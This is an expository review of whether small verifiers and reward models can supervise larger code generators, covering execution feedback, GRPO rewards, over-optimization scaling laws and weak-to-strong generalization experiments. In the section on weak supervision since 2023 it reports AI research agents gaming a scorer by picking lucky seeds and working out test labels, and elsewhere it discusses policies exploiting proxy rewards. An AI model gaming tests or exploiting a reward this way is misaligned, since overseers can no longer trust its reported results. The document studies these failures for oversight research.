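# Can Small Verifiers Supervise Much Larger Code Generators?

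## What it means for a small verifier to supervise a larger generator

In research on AI-written code, a verifier is anything that judges whether a program is correct. It can be a suite of tests, a general-purpose language model prompted for a verdict, or a model trained for the purpose. The model that writes the programs is the generator. A small verifier supervises a larger generator when its judgments decide which of the generator's programs people keep, or which ones the generator learns to write more often.

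Interest in this arrangement comes mostly from reinforcement learning, a standard way of improving code models. The generator (called the policy during training) writes several programs for each problem, a sandbox runs them on tests, and an update makes the programs that passed more likely. These rewards are called execution feedback, and they are no more reliable than the tests.

Good tests are scarce. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on two collections of problems: DeepCoder, with 24,000 contest problems and verified tests, and KodCode, a much larger synthetic collection with machine-made tests. Training on KodCode used nearly twice as much data but produced a lower average benchmark score, 11.5 against 14.4. The problems also differed, so the tests may not explain the whole gap. Tests can also accept wrong programs or reject correct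 ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, cites work that expanded the tests in HumanEval, a popular set of short Python problems, 80-fold. Measured pass rates fell by up to 28.9%, because the original tests had missed errors in many programs. Some tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues, have the opposite fault. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% of which had tests that reject working solutions.

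Avoiding execution saves much more time on some tasks than on others. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, cite machine learning tasks where one run can take nine hours, as well as the work of setting up environments and dependencies. The savings are much smaller for short programs. When *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) replaced test execution with static checks, which look for defects in the code without running it, the time per training sample fell from 29.3 seconds to 26.5.

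A reward model, meaning a trained verifier that reads a program and returns a number without running it, would in principle get around all of this. But it has to be small, or much of the saving disappears. A policy may write eight programs for each of many thousands of problems, and a verifier of the same size that reasons at length about every one could easily cost as much to run as the policy. Hence the interest in a high size ratio, the generator's parameter count divided by the verifier's. (Safety researchers care about a close relative of this question, weak-to-strong supervision, in which a less capable model's judgments train or select the outputs of a more capable one.)

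### Picking, rewarding and writing tests

A verifier can do three jobs. It can score N finished programs sampled from the generator and keep the highest-scoring one, which is called best-of-N. It can supply the reward while a policy trains. Or it can write tests, which a computer then runs.

To pick the best of several programs, a verifier only needs to get the top of its ranking right. To provide a reward for training, it must also score mediocre programs accurately, and stay accurate as training pushes the generator toward whatever the verifier scores highly. *SWE-RM* (2025), which introduces a reward model for software engineering agents, reports two verifiers that were almost equally good at picking the best attempt but gave very different results in reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (2025) similarly finds that, for reward models in general, accuracy on its benchmark is a good guide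 to best-of-N performance. For training, high accuracy is necessary but does not guarantee good results.

Theory also helps explain the gap. The usual measure of a reward model is the share of output pairs that it ranks in the right order, which ignores how far apart the scores are. A reward model could give gibberish a score of −1, every plausible but wrong program 0.500, and every correct program 0.501. Its ranking would be perfect, so it would be ideal for best-of-N. But the reward would barely vary among the programs that a decent policy actually writes, so the expected reward would have almost no gradient for training to follow. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance of the reward over the initial policy's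 outputs. For a simplified kind of policy, they also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a verifier that works well for training one generator may work badly for another.

Pooled test scores can also mislead. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) compared six methods that use a model's output probabilities or internal activations to predict whether a program is correct without running it. The predictions carried over from one benchmark to another fairly well, largely because the methods had learned which problems the model tends to fail. The methods were limited in how well they could rank several programs for the same problem, which both best-of-N and the most common form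 of reinforcement learning for code require.

Writing tests is a different skill again. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) requires a test suite to be sound, meaning that the reference solution passes, and discriminating, meaning that plausible wrong solutions fail. The model has to choose revealing inputs and work out the right answers, but it doesn't have to read any program. Its mistakes also have a different effect, because a single wrong expected output fails every correct program for that problem. Such errors were common in one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, where 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected the reference solution.

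### From verdicts to training signal

For a verifier that answers yes or no, two rates describe the errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct programs that it accepts. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong programs that it accepts. Youden's index combines them:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one whose verdicts carry no information has J = 0. Plain accuracy is a poor substitute. If 2% of the programs for a hard problem are correct, a verifier that rejects everything is right 98% of the time, with a J of zero. J has its own blind spot, since it ignores how common correct programs are. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, J is a respectable 0.8, but out of a thousand programs for that hard problem the verifier would accept 18 correct ones and 98 wrong ones. (J also appears in theories of how fast a policy learns from noisy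 rewards.)

What a wrong verdict does in training depends on the algorithm. Most of the experiments on code use GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which scores each program against the others in its group. The policy writes $G$ programs for one problem, the verifier gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and program $i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \epsilon}$$

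where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the program more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size sets how hard the update pushes.

A perfect verifier scoring eight programs, two of them correct, gives 1 to each correct program and 0 to the rest. The scores have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct program therefore gets a normalized score of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58.

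If the verifier also accepts one wrong program, the mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.484, so the three accepted programs each get +1.29 and the other five get −0.77. The wrong program is reinforced as strongly as each correct one, so it receives a third of the group's total positive reinforcement. The correct programs are reinforced about a quarter less than before. This verifier is still good by the usual measure, with a J of 0.83 on this group, because it accepted both correct programs and only one of the six wrong ones.

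If the verifier instead rejects one of the two correct programs and makes no other error, the other correct program gets an advantage of +2.65 and the remaining seven, including the rejected correct one, get −0.38. The update still favours a correct program, but it reinforces a narrower range of correct solutions. If all eight programs receive the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

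Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold in practice for GRPO. GRPO's division by the standard deviation should soften the variance problem from the previous section, because it stretches small reward differences within a group, but it would stretch small random differences just as much.

### Is checking easier than writing?

The hope for small verifiers rests on the common intuition that checking work takes less ability than producing it. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike presents this as a general principle for overseeing AI, and gives the example that a bug is much easier to confirm once someone else has pointed it out. Jason Wei goes further in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, arguing that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify.

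The best formal support comes from a second paper led by Noam Razin. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, study a verifier that looks as if it ought to need generating ability. An implicit reward model scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by how much training has raised the model's own probability of writing it:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

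Here $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Rewarding correct answers therefore means making them more probable. This might suggest that such a model can only verify answers it can write.

A model can be a perfect verifier and still almost never generate a correct response. Suppose we multiply the original model's probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leave the incorrect ones alone, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. A response's reward is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its new probability to its original one, so rescaling shifts all rewards for a prompt by the same amount, and every correct response scores exactly $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. The new model is therefore a perfect verifier, but its total probability of generating a correct response is at most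 $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the original model's. If that factor is 100 and the original model wrote a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new model writes one at most once in ten billion.

The experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Finding one is hard in general, but checking a proposed route only requires looking up whether each step is an edge. The researchers trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on 1,000 pairs of routes through ten-vertex graphs, with one valid and one invalid route in each pair. On 200 new pairs, the implicit reward model scored the valid route higher 99.3% of the time, and a conventional reward model did so 98.0% of the time. The implicit model produced no valid cycles when asked to write a route for each graph in the training and test sets.

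So verifying doesn't require generating, which removes one objection to small verifiers. But the theorem only shows that a suitable verifier exists. Its construction starts from knowledge of which responses are correct, and it doesn't imply that training will find such a verifier for code.

The Hamiltonian cycle is also an easy case for verification, because the answer contains the evidence needed to check it and ten lookups are enough. A program is correct only if it does the right thing on every permitted input, and its text doesn't show what it will do. In the extreme case, checking is harder than writing. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Leike's bug is easy to confirm because one failing input proves a program wrong, but there is no equally short proof that a program is right. Wei concedes much of this. He calls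 reading code to check its correctness tedious, gives some data processing programs as cases where checking takes as long as writing, and credits the asymmetry in coding problems to test cases with ample coverage, which a learned verifier is supposed to replace.

Without tests to run, a verifier has to predict execution, at least in part. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, measured this on 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, giving models the source and an input and asking for the exact output. The best setting, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning, got 93.0% right on inputs that led to shorter runs and 77.0% on longer ones. With minimum reasoning, the same model got 46.2% and 32.9%. If a verdict depends on five such predictions and the errors are independent, all five are right about 70% of the time at 93%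 accuracy and 27% of the time at 77%. Real errors probably cluster on the difficult programs, and a verifier can sometimes recognise a familiar algorithm or an obvious bug without tracing the code, so these estimates are pessimistic. Still, prediction gets harder as runs get longer, a difficulty that doesn't arise when checking a proposed Hamiltonian cycle.

Small models can get much better at predicting what a program will output. Maimon and colleagues fine-tuned models on step-by-step descriptions of real program runs, and accuracy at predicting the output of short Python functions rose from 37.5% to 68.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 75.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The skill also seems fairly separate from writing code. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment with Meta's Code World Model in which training on execution traces raised an 8-billion-parameter model's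 output prediction from 44.6% to 73.9%, while its score on SWE-bench Verified went from 18.6% to 18.4%. These results are arguably better evidence for small verifiers than the Hamiltonian cycles, because they concern programs. But when Maimon and colleagues used predicted outputs to choose between programs, they compared the predictions with the expected outputs of existing tests, so their method replaces the sandbox but still needs someone to supply the tests.

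### What counts as weak, and what counts as cheap

In the literature, a weak or small verifier can be one that has fewer parameters than the generator, took less compute to train, or is less accurate. In practice, a verifier may meet one of these definitions without meeting all of them.

Chen and colleagues' results show that parameter count and accuracy are only loosely related. On the shorter runs, the same 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 82.0% with reasoning on and 12.2% with it off. With reasoning on, it also beat GPT-5.6 Sol at minimal reasoning, which scored 46.2%, though providers define these settings differently, so the comparison between models is rough. Parameter count doesn't determine training compute either, since a 3-billion-parameter model can be trained on an enormous amount of specialised data. Accuracy also depends on the task. A verifier can be much worse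 than the generator at writing programs but better at judging them, which is what people hope for when they use a small verifier.

Parameter count isn't always clear either. The *SWE-RM* reward model has 30 billion parameters but activates only 3 billion of them at a time. A 300-billion-parameter generator would be 10 or 100 times larger, depending on which number one uses.

"Cheaply trained" usually refers to the final training run of the verifier, and that leaves out a good deal:

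- The labels. To train their reward model, Zhu and colleagues first put an 8-billion-parameter policy through GRPO on DeepCoder's verified problems, with real tests, and then sorted its programs by whether they passed every test. The verifier spares later users the tests because its makers had already paid for them.
- Help from larger models. Maimon and colleagues recorded runs of about 30 million functions and had a 32-billion-parameter model turn the traces into roughly 80 million plain-language descriptions.
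- The training recipe. *Aletheia* (2026) identifies three main drivers of cost and performance for code verifiers: having the verifier write out its reasoning, learning from wrong judgments as well as right ones, and on-policy training, which means training on outputs freshly sampled from the model's current version. Its full recipe performs best, but justifies its cost only when the verifier will face generators of different ability or programs altered to fool it.
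- The running cost. A verifier that reasons before each verdict pays for that reasoning on every program the policy writes, for as long as training lasts.

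## Three earlier experiments on small supervisors, 2021 to 2023

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers at OpenAI published three experiments in which a small model supervised a larger one. The experiments separate effects that are hard to tell apart in the later work on code, though none of them trained a code generator.

### A small verifier for a large maths model

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues applied best-of-N to school mathematics. They commissioned GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps to solve, and fine-tuned a GPT-3 generator on 7,500 of them. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to every training problem. The researchers marked a solution correct if its final answer was right, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict those marks. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to each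 problem and the verifier chose one.

With 6 billion parameters in each model, this slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to answer in one attempt, so the verifier was worth about as much as a 30-fold increase in size. (It wasn't cheaper to run. Judging by parameter counts, writing and reading 100 solutions with 6-billion-parameter models takes about seven times the computation of writing one with the large model.)

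The generator and verifier were normally the same size. In one comparison the researchers varied their sizes separately, and a large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspected the verifiers often relied on fairly coarse cues to distinguish between solutions from a given generator, and did little thorough checking.

This comparison suggests that extra parameters do more good in the generator than in the verifier, at least for picking answers to these problems. It doesn't show that a small verifier judges as well as a large one, because a large generator writes more correct solutions to begin with, which raises the share of accepted solutions that are correct. Suppose a small verifier accepts 80% of correct solutions and 20% of incorrect ones. If the generator is right half the time, 80% of the accepted solutions are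 correct. If a better verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones, but its generator is right only a fifth of the time, 69% of the accepted solutions are correct.

The conditions were also favourable. Every verifier learned from solutions to problems with known answers, which serve the same purpose in maths as tests do in code. With few training problems, verification didn't help, and the 6-billion-parameter verifiers needed more problems than the 175-billion-parameter ones to beat plain fine-tuning.

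Later work on code supports the suspicion about coarse cues. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built a test in which a model labels solutions to programming problems as right or wrong. They sampled the solutions from various language models and balanced the labels at every difficulty level, so that difficulty would not predict correctness. AI agents working on the task still found a shortcut. They grouped the solutions by which model had written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. A verifier that learned this cue would score well on a benchmark with many generators, but the cue would be useless in reinforcement learning, where a single policy writes every program.

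Cobbe and colleagues also found that the 6-billion-parameter verifier's results improved as it picked from more solutions per problem, up to 400, and then got worse. They thought this was because a wider search eventually turns up wrong solutions that fool the verifier.

### How far one can optimize against a small reward model

Over-optimization occurs when optimizing against a verifier keeps raising its score past the point where true quality starts to fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this effect depends on the size of the reward model. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, and they used 90,000 of these comparisons to train "proxy" reward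 models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For best-of-N it is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10 for 60,000. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

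$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The two methods have separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how much true quality improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

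Setting the derivatives to zero shows that true quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-N and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The gain at the reinforcement learning peak is $\beta$ times $d$. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed with the size of the proxy reward model, while $\beta$ fell steadily as the proxies got larger. Small changes in $\beta$ have a large effect. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the peak is at a KL divergence of 7.4, with a gain of 1.36. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 moves the peak to a KL divergence of 20 and raises the gain to 1.79. A larger proxy therefore allows more optimization and produces a better policy.

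Gao and colleagues also replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion parameters. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, this raised the ratio of policy size to proxy size from 100 to 500. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to over-optimize sooner. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

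A generator five times larger was no quicker to exploit the same scorer, which is probably the most encouraging finding of the three experiments for anyone hoping to use a small verifier. But the researchers tested only two policy sizes. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) later varied the sizes of both judge and policy. The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the judges had 0.6 to 14 billion. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories, the judge picked the better one, and the update raised the probability of that story relative to the other. Some judges reasoned before answering, and others answered directly. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes served as the gold evaluator.

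Among judges that answered directly, larger ones trained better 4-billion-parameter policies, and the gains continued even once the judge was larger than the policy. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the direct judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, so accuracy was a poor guide to which judge to use. When judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, the direct judge's policy peaked at a gold rating of 961. The reasoning judge's policy peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460, so the gold rating can fall a long way even when the judge is as large as the policy. The gold evaluator may have favoured policies trained by direct judges, because it also answered directly and had the same kind of training. A limited check with a different evaluator was inconclusive.

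Gao and colleagues found that more training data also made a reward model safer to optimize against, but they couldn't find a clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which true rewards follow a normal distribution:

$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gain in true reward, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true rewards, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the bound, and more data raises it only very slowly. With $p = 1$, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the bound by 37%.

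To test this, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label pairs of responses from a 4-billion-parameter generator, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best true quality that each proxy could reach closely followed the square root of $\ln M$, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The pattern roughly held even when a third of the labels were flipped. The first few thousand labels provide much of the benefit, which is encouraging for training on a small budget. But the experiment only selected or reweighted finished responses, so we don't yet know whether the law holds when a policy trains against the proxy.

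### Strong students of weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used small models as stand-ins for the people. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a large model on these weak labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a copy of the large model on true labels, which gives a ceiling. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

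$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher is 70% accurate, the student trained on its labels is 75% accurate, and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The student beat its teacher in almost every combination, but the margin depended heavily on the task.

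| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, converted to yes-or-no questions | Above 20% even with very weak teachers; often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80%, with the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles (find the best move) | Near zero with the smallest teachers; above 40% for some small gaps | Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before |
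| Reward modeling (predict which chat reply people prefer) | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Fine-tuning on the text of the replies first added roughly 10 to 20 points |

Reward modeling is the closest of these to verifying code, and it had the worst results. The small model's labels were used to train a large reward model, which would then have to score every output, whereas small verifiers are attractive because the small model does the scoring.

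Burns and colleagues argue that a student can outperform its teacher because pretraining already gives a strong model a good grasp of many tasks, so the weak labels mainly specify which task to do. The teacher's mistakes seem to be harder to learn than the correct pattern. Larger students reproduced those mistakes less often than smaller ones, even though training rewarded them for matching the teacher's labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) adds that the student and teacher have different knowledge. A student that starts at 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70% accuracy, because it keeps some knowledge that the teacher lacks.

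The advantage fades if training continues too long. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then started to fall within the first pass through the data, because the student was learning the teacher's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 points of PGR in reward modeling, but finding that moment requires true labels.

### Why a policy is different from a student

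None of this carries over easily to a policy that trains against a fixed weak scorer. The student learns from examples that someone else chose, so a rare mistake by the teacher stays rare, but the policy writes its own examples, and training makes it write more of whatever the scorer rates highly, including outputs it rates highly by mistake.

Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts any program written in a certain style. On a hard problem, the policy writes a correct program once in 10,000 attempts and a wrong one in that style once in 1,000. In a fixed sample of its programs, the verifier mislabels 0.1%, and a strong student trained on those labels might well not learn the mistake. In reinforcement learning, both kinds of program get the same reward. If training raises their probabilities in proportion, the wrong programs stay ten times as common as the correct ones. A policy that ends up writing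 only accepted programs would be wrong ten times out of eleven.

The worst cases also differ. A student that fits its weak labels perfectly is as good as its teacher, while a policy that fits a weak scorer perfectly produces whatever that scorer rates highest, which could be worse than what the policy wrote before training. Burns and colleagues didn't run the reinforcement learning step, which they listed as future work.

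PGR isn't much use for this step, because its zero point is the teacher's own performance and a reward model doesn't write programs. A better measure for code is the share of execution gain recovered, which is the improvement from training on a verifier's rewards divided by the improvement from training on real tests. If a policy solves 40% of problems before training, 46% after training with a verifier and 50% after training with tests, the share is 0.6.

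### Weak supervision since 2023

Wen and colleagues have since improved greatly on the 2023 results for preference data like that used in reward modeling, at least with small models. Their teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and their student had 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods on chat preferences and got a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

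That number is probably too high, since the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to pick lucky random seeds or work out test labels. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, says that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. Tests of the methods on new tasks, with some retuning, provide better evidence. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in judging maths solutions and 0.47 in judging programs. The second-best recovered 0.75 in maths but made judgments of programs worse. That method relied heavily on the student's untrained judgment, which was much weaker for code.

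Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences, estimates the teacher's TPR and FPR separately for each example from signals such as the teacher's confidence and whether the strong model agrees. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine the weak label with the strong model's opinion. When the researchers tried this on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, it improved results by half a point, which was within the noise. The strong model's preferences, at least as they measured them, were too weak to correct the labels. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports that gains from weak-to-strong training on one kind of preference data can fail to carry over to another.

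In reinforcement learning, the most direct test of a weak scorer outside code is still the story-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues, where the judges were seldom much smaller than the policies. In much of the other recent work, the weak model passes on something other than verdicts. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) starts with a small model that has already been through reinforcement learning. The strong student writes its own answers, and the training signal is how much more likely the small model is to write them than it was before that training. This is the implicit reward from the previous section, applied to the outputs of a different, larger model. The method aims to pass on what the small model learned from its training without the limits of its ability, which a student risks picking up when it imitates a weaker model outright.

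*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) objects that methods of this kind still give the student a target derived from the weak model. In reverse distillation, the student trains on its own rewards, and the change in the small model only adjusts the size of each update. For code, methods that use a weak-model target could confine slow test runs to the small model, where each training run costs less. Reverse distillation would still need a verifier for the large model's programs. Both approaches need reliable rewards at the start to train the small model.

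## Small rankers for a larger generator's programs, with and without tests

The OpenAI experiments used maths answers, chat replies and chess moves, so they didn't measure how well a small model can rank programs. Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reward Models Enable Scalable Code Verification by Trading Accuracy for Throughput*. They trained reward models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to rank 128 programs per problem, written by generators with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, so the largest generator was 28 times the size of the smallest ranker. They also measured throughput, the number of programs each method can process per second, because a verifier that is less accurate than a test suite is only worth using if it is faster or uses less compute.

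### Training and scoring the rankers

A 7-billion-parameter generator wrote the training programs, making 128 attempts at each problem in CodeContests, a set of programming contest problems, and GSM8K, the school maths problems from the previous section. It answered the GSM8K problems with short Python programs. The researchers ran every program on all of its problem's tests, discarded problems that didn't have both a correct and an incorrect program, and sampled up to six correct-incorrect pairs from each remaining problem. A single 48-gigabyte GPU was enough to train a ranker, but the labels required complete test suites for thousands of problems.

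Each pair contributes a Bradley-Terry loss, named after a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(R(x, c^+) - R(x, c^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $R$ is the ranker's score, $x$ is the problem, $c^+$ is the correct program and $c^-$ is the incorrect one. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the correct program is ahead by 2, and rises to 2.13 if it is behind by 2, so pairs in the wrong order have the most influence on training. Adding the same number to every score for a problem leaves the loss unchanged. The ranker therefore learns which of two programs is more likely to be correct, but we can't necessarily tell from its scores whether any program for the problem is correct.

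One could instead train a ranker to predict the share of tests that a program passes. Orlanski and colleagues decided against partial credit because any threshold for it would be arbitrary. *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment* (2026), which trains a model to rank programs by reinforcement learning, also argues against partial credit, because a program that fails one edge case is still wrong and the share of tests it passes depends partly on how many happen to cover the same fault.

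To score a ranking, the researchers used best-of-k, the probability that the top-ranked program is correct when one draws $k$ of the $n$ programs at random:

$$\text{Best-of-}k = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}} \sum_{i=0}^{n-k} \binom{n-i-1}{k-1} \alpha_i$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is 1 if the program with $i$ others ranked above it is correct, and 0 otherwise. That program is the highest-ranked in a draw only if the draw includes it and none of those above it, which happens in $\binom{n-i-1}{k-1}$ of the draws. With $n = 128$ and $k = 64$, the first-ranked program gets half the weight, the second about a quarter and the third about an eighth. A perfect ranking scores only 50% on a problem with a single correct program, because half the draws don't include that program.

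### One real test beats either ranker

These are the results on CodeContests with the 14-billion-parameter generator. The costs are based on the measured throughput and the paper's January 2026 prices for Amazon's cloud, about $3 an hour for either the GPU or a 64-core machine.

| Method | Best-of-64 | Programs per second | Cost per 100,000 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B ranker alone | 11.0% | 59.8 | $1.39 |
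| 1.5B ranker alone | 12.9% | 23.5 | $3.55 |
| One test, no ranker | 22.8% | 132.9 | $0.64 |
| One test, then 1.5B ranker | 25.5% | 52.5 | $1.59 |
| Ten tests, no ranker | 25.8% | 120.5 | $0.71 |
| Ten tests, then 1.5B ranker | 28.1% | 57.5 | $1.45 |
| Full test suite | 32.0% | 3.7 | $23.38 |

The methods without a ranker sort programs by the number of tests passed and break ties in favour of the program the generator wrote most often. Their costs are based on the 64-core machine.

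The larger ranker alone is six times faster than the full suite but gets only 40% of its score. One real test alone scores much higher and takes less than a fifth of the time. Adding the ranker after that test raises the score by 2.8 points, which closes 30% of the remaining gap to the full suite. Filtering with the test first also reduces the ranker's compute, because it removes 85% of the program text the ranker would have to read. After ten tests, the choice of ranker hardly affects the score, and the smaller one scores 28.0%.

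Another option is to run ten tests on every program and the full suite on the programs that survive. About 10% of the program text gets through ten tests. If the survivors took no longer to test than the average program, this would match the full suite's accuracy for around $3 per 100,000 programs. They would probably take longer, since the filter uses a short time limit and keeps programs that exceed it. Even so, a ranker that saves money over running every test on every program may save much less over testing in stages.

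The ranker's speed advantage also depends on the tests being slow. On GSM8K, which has one quick test per problem, the full check processed 153 of the 14-billion-parameter generator's programs per second, while the 1.5-billion-parameter ranker processed 128.

In these combined methods, the ranker is never given the test results. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) also keeps execution results and model judgments separate until the final ranking, but for Verilog, a language that describes computer hardware. In its experiments, letting the judgment depend on the execution result hurt performance.

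### Does the ranker fall behind as the generator grows?

On CodeContests, the ranker's score as a share of the full suite's did not fall as generators got larger. We might expect it to fall if larger generators made mistakes that a small ranker couldn't detect. The last two columns show how many points the 1.5-billion-parameter ranker adds after one test, compared with breaking ties by counting identical programs.

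| Generator | Full suite, CodeContests | 1.5B ranker alone | Share of full suite | Points added after one test, CodeContests | Points added after one test, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 28% | +0.6 | +10.1 |
| 1.5B | 7.8% | 2.6% | 33% | +0.7 | +5.7 |
| 3B | 14.9% | 5.8% | 39% | +1.7 | +1.6 |
| 7B | 20.7% | 6.4% | 31% | +1.2 | −1.7 |
| 14B | 32.0% | 12.9% | 40% | +2.8 | −1.8 |

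The share rises from 28% to 40%, with a dip at 7 billion parameters. The dip is odd because the rankers learned from programs written by the generator of that size. It may be noise, because the test set has only 165 problems and the smallest generator's share depends on a handful of them.

The share of the full suite's score can overstate how useful a ranker is, though, because even a random choice does better when the generator is better. This is easy to correct for on GSM8K, where the single test makes the reported pass rate equal to the share of distinct programs that are correct. That share rises from 19% for the smallest generator to 88% for the largest. The ranker's gain, as a fraction of the possible improvement over a random choice, falls from 64% to 58%, 52%, 40% and 35% as the generator improves. These figures are approximate because best-of-64 also counts duplicate programs, but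 they suggest that the ranker gets less useful with better generators, even though its share of the full suite's score on GSM8K rises from 73% to 93%.

The HumanEval column shows a similar decline. With the smallest generator, adding the ranker after one test raised the score by ten points. With the two largest, picking the program that the generator wrote most often would have worked better than using the ranker. A plausible reason is that a strong generator writes the same solutions repeatedly on easy problems, and those solutions are usually correct, so counting duplicates is a good way to choose. Counting duplicates helps much less on CodeContests, where about 120 of the largest generator's 128 programs were distinct and correct ones were rare. On that benchmark, the ranker helped more as the generator got larger.

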